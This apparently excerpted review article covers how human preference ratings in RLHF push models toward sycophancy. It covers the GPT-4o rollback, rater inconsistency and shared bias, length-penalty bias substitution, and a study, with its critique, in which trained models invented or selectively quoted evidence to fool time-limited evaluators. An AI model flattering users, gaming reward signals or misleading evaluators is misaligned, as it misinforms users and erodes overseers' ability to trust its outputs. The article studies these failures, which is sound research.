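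OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

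A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a truthful answer 1 higher than an agreeable one, and the user ratings score the agreeable answer 1.5 higher. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the truthful answer is ahead by 0.25. At 50%, the agreeable answer is ahead by 0.25. If agreeable answers start at a 10% share and β = 0.1, their share after training is 1% with the 30% weight and 58% with the 50% weight.

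OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both recorded whether users liked the answers, so the trial compared the student with its teacher instead of with the true rule.

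The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. They expect the most bias when people judge answers to their own prompts, as users do when they give thumbs ratings. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no measurements of the effect or results from training the model without the user ratings. It also made several changes at once, so the accounts make it plausible that biased ratings contributed but do not establish how much. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

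### How far the labels favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) examines three datasets of human comparisons and suggests that the bias in raters' labels is smaller than the simple account implies. On average, the preferred answers were more validating, but the difference was small and often largest where agreement was appropriate. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and there was almost no difference in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people judge answers to their own prompts, so the slight effect there is also weak support for the conjecture about self-rating.

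A reward model can still learn to favour agreement from such data. If most users' claims are correct, raters who reward accuracy will usually reward agreement too. Suppose 80% of users are right, and agreeing is better by 1 when they are right and worse by 1 when they are wrong. A reward model that cannot tell true claims from false ones cannot distinguish the choices of unbiased raters from the earlier choices with a fifth of the labels flipped. It therefore scores agreement 0.57 higher even when the user is wrong, which is slightly more than the 0.5 in the muscle example, although the labels are unbiased. The remedy here is a reward model that can check the facts, because new raters would produce the same labels.

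### Inconsistent raters

Some ratings may not reflect a settled judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

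In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, such inconsistency did not average out as random flips do in reward learning. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Reversing the verdict does not necessarily correct it. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. The measure of inconsistency also uses just seven pairs of similar prompts, only three of which were equivalent in meaning. On those three, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model. They also found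 that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

### Biases that more raters do not remove

Raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers the possibility that stress from long exposure to disturbing material leads raters to prefer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under this stress, and the stress raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ, regardless of the number of raters. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an answer that should be chosen 50% of the time is chosen 53% of the time. The reward model then scores the validating answer 0.12 higher than the alternative,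 and training with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 3.3.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Their average is then only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. The standard error of the 53% rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, so the shift would be indistinguishable from sampling error. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal the shift either, because they would share the bias.

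These figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little on people who compare chatbot answers.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing a known bias can make matters worse, because two biases can partly cancel out. Suppose the raters in the muscle example also like long answers, and the truthful answer is longer because it has to explain the correction. If its length adds 0.7 to its score, the truthful answer scores 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 and the agreeable one 1.5. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives the agreeable answer 1.5% of the time. If engineers remove the bonus for length, the agreeable answer is ahead by 0.5 and its share rises to 94%. Answers also become shorter, so the change would look like a success on a test of length.

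Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this kind of substitution between length and confidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each setting four times. The results changed as follows from no penalty to the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
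|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy, so Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to the penalty. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

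They found a similar link between length and agreement in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, as in the muscle example, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their own training runs.

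Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The same corrected reward model can lead to either outcome, depending on the policy that training starts from. Engineers therefore have to train a policy, or at least apply best-of-n sampling, and measure several features of the resulting answers. The same test would apply to a penalty on agreement. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough measurements to show that the method removed a bias without introducing another in its place.

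### Training that made evaluators easier to mislead

Raters can also reward a false answer because they don't notice it is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its rewards came from reward models trained on human judgements. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

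People then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for answers under one of the reward models and by 18.3 for programs. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively from the source to support their answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read.

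Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up explain much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. As the teacher, it lacked part of the true rule, and the student could not learn that part from anywhere else.

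Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model that could read whole passages, gave the reward model the passages too, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the criticism posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies also cut long texts in training. The researchers also say they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long sources.

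The new experiment covers one of the two reward models for the reading task, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that training on users' approval can produce misleading assistants, and doubt only that the original experiments show how much this happens in ordinary training on hired raters' judgements.
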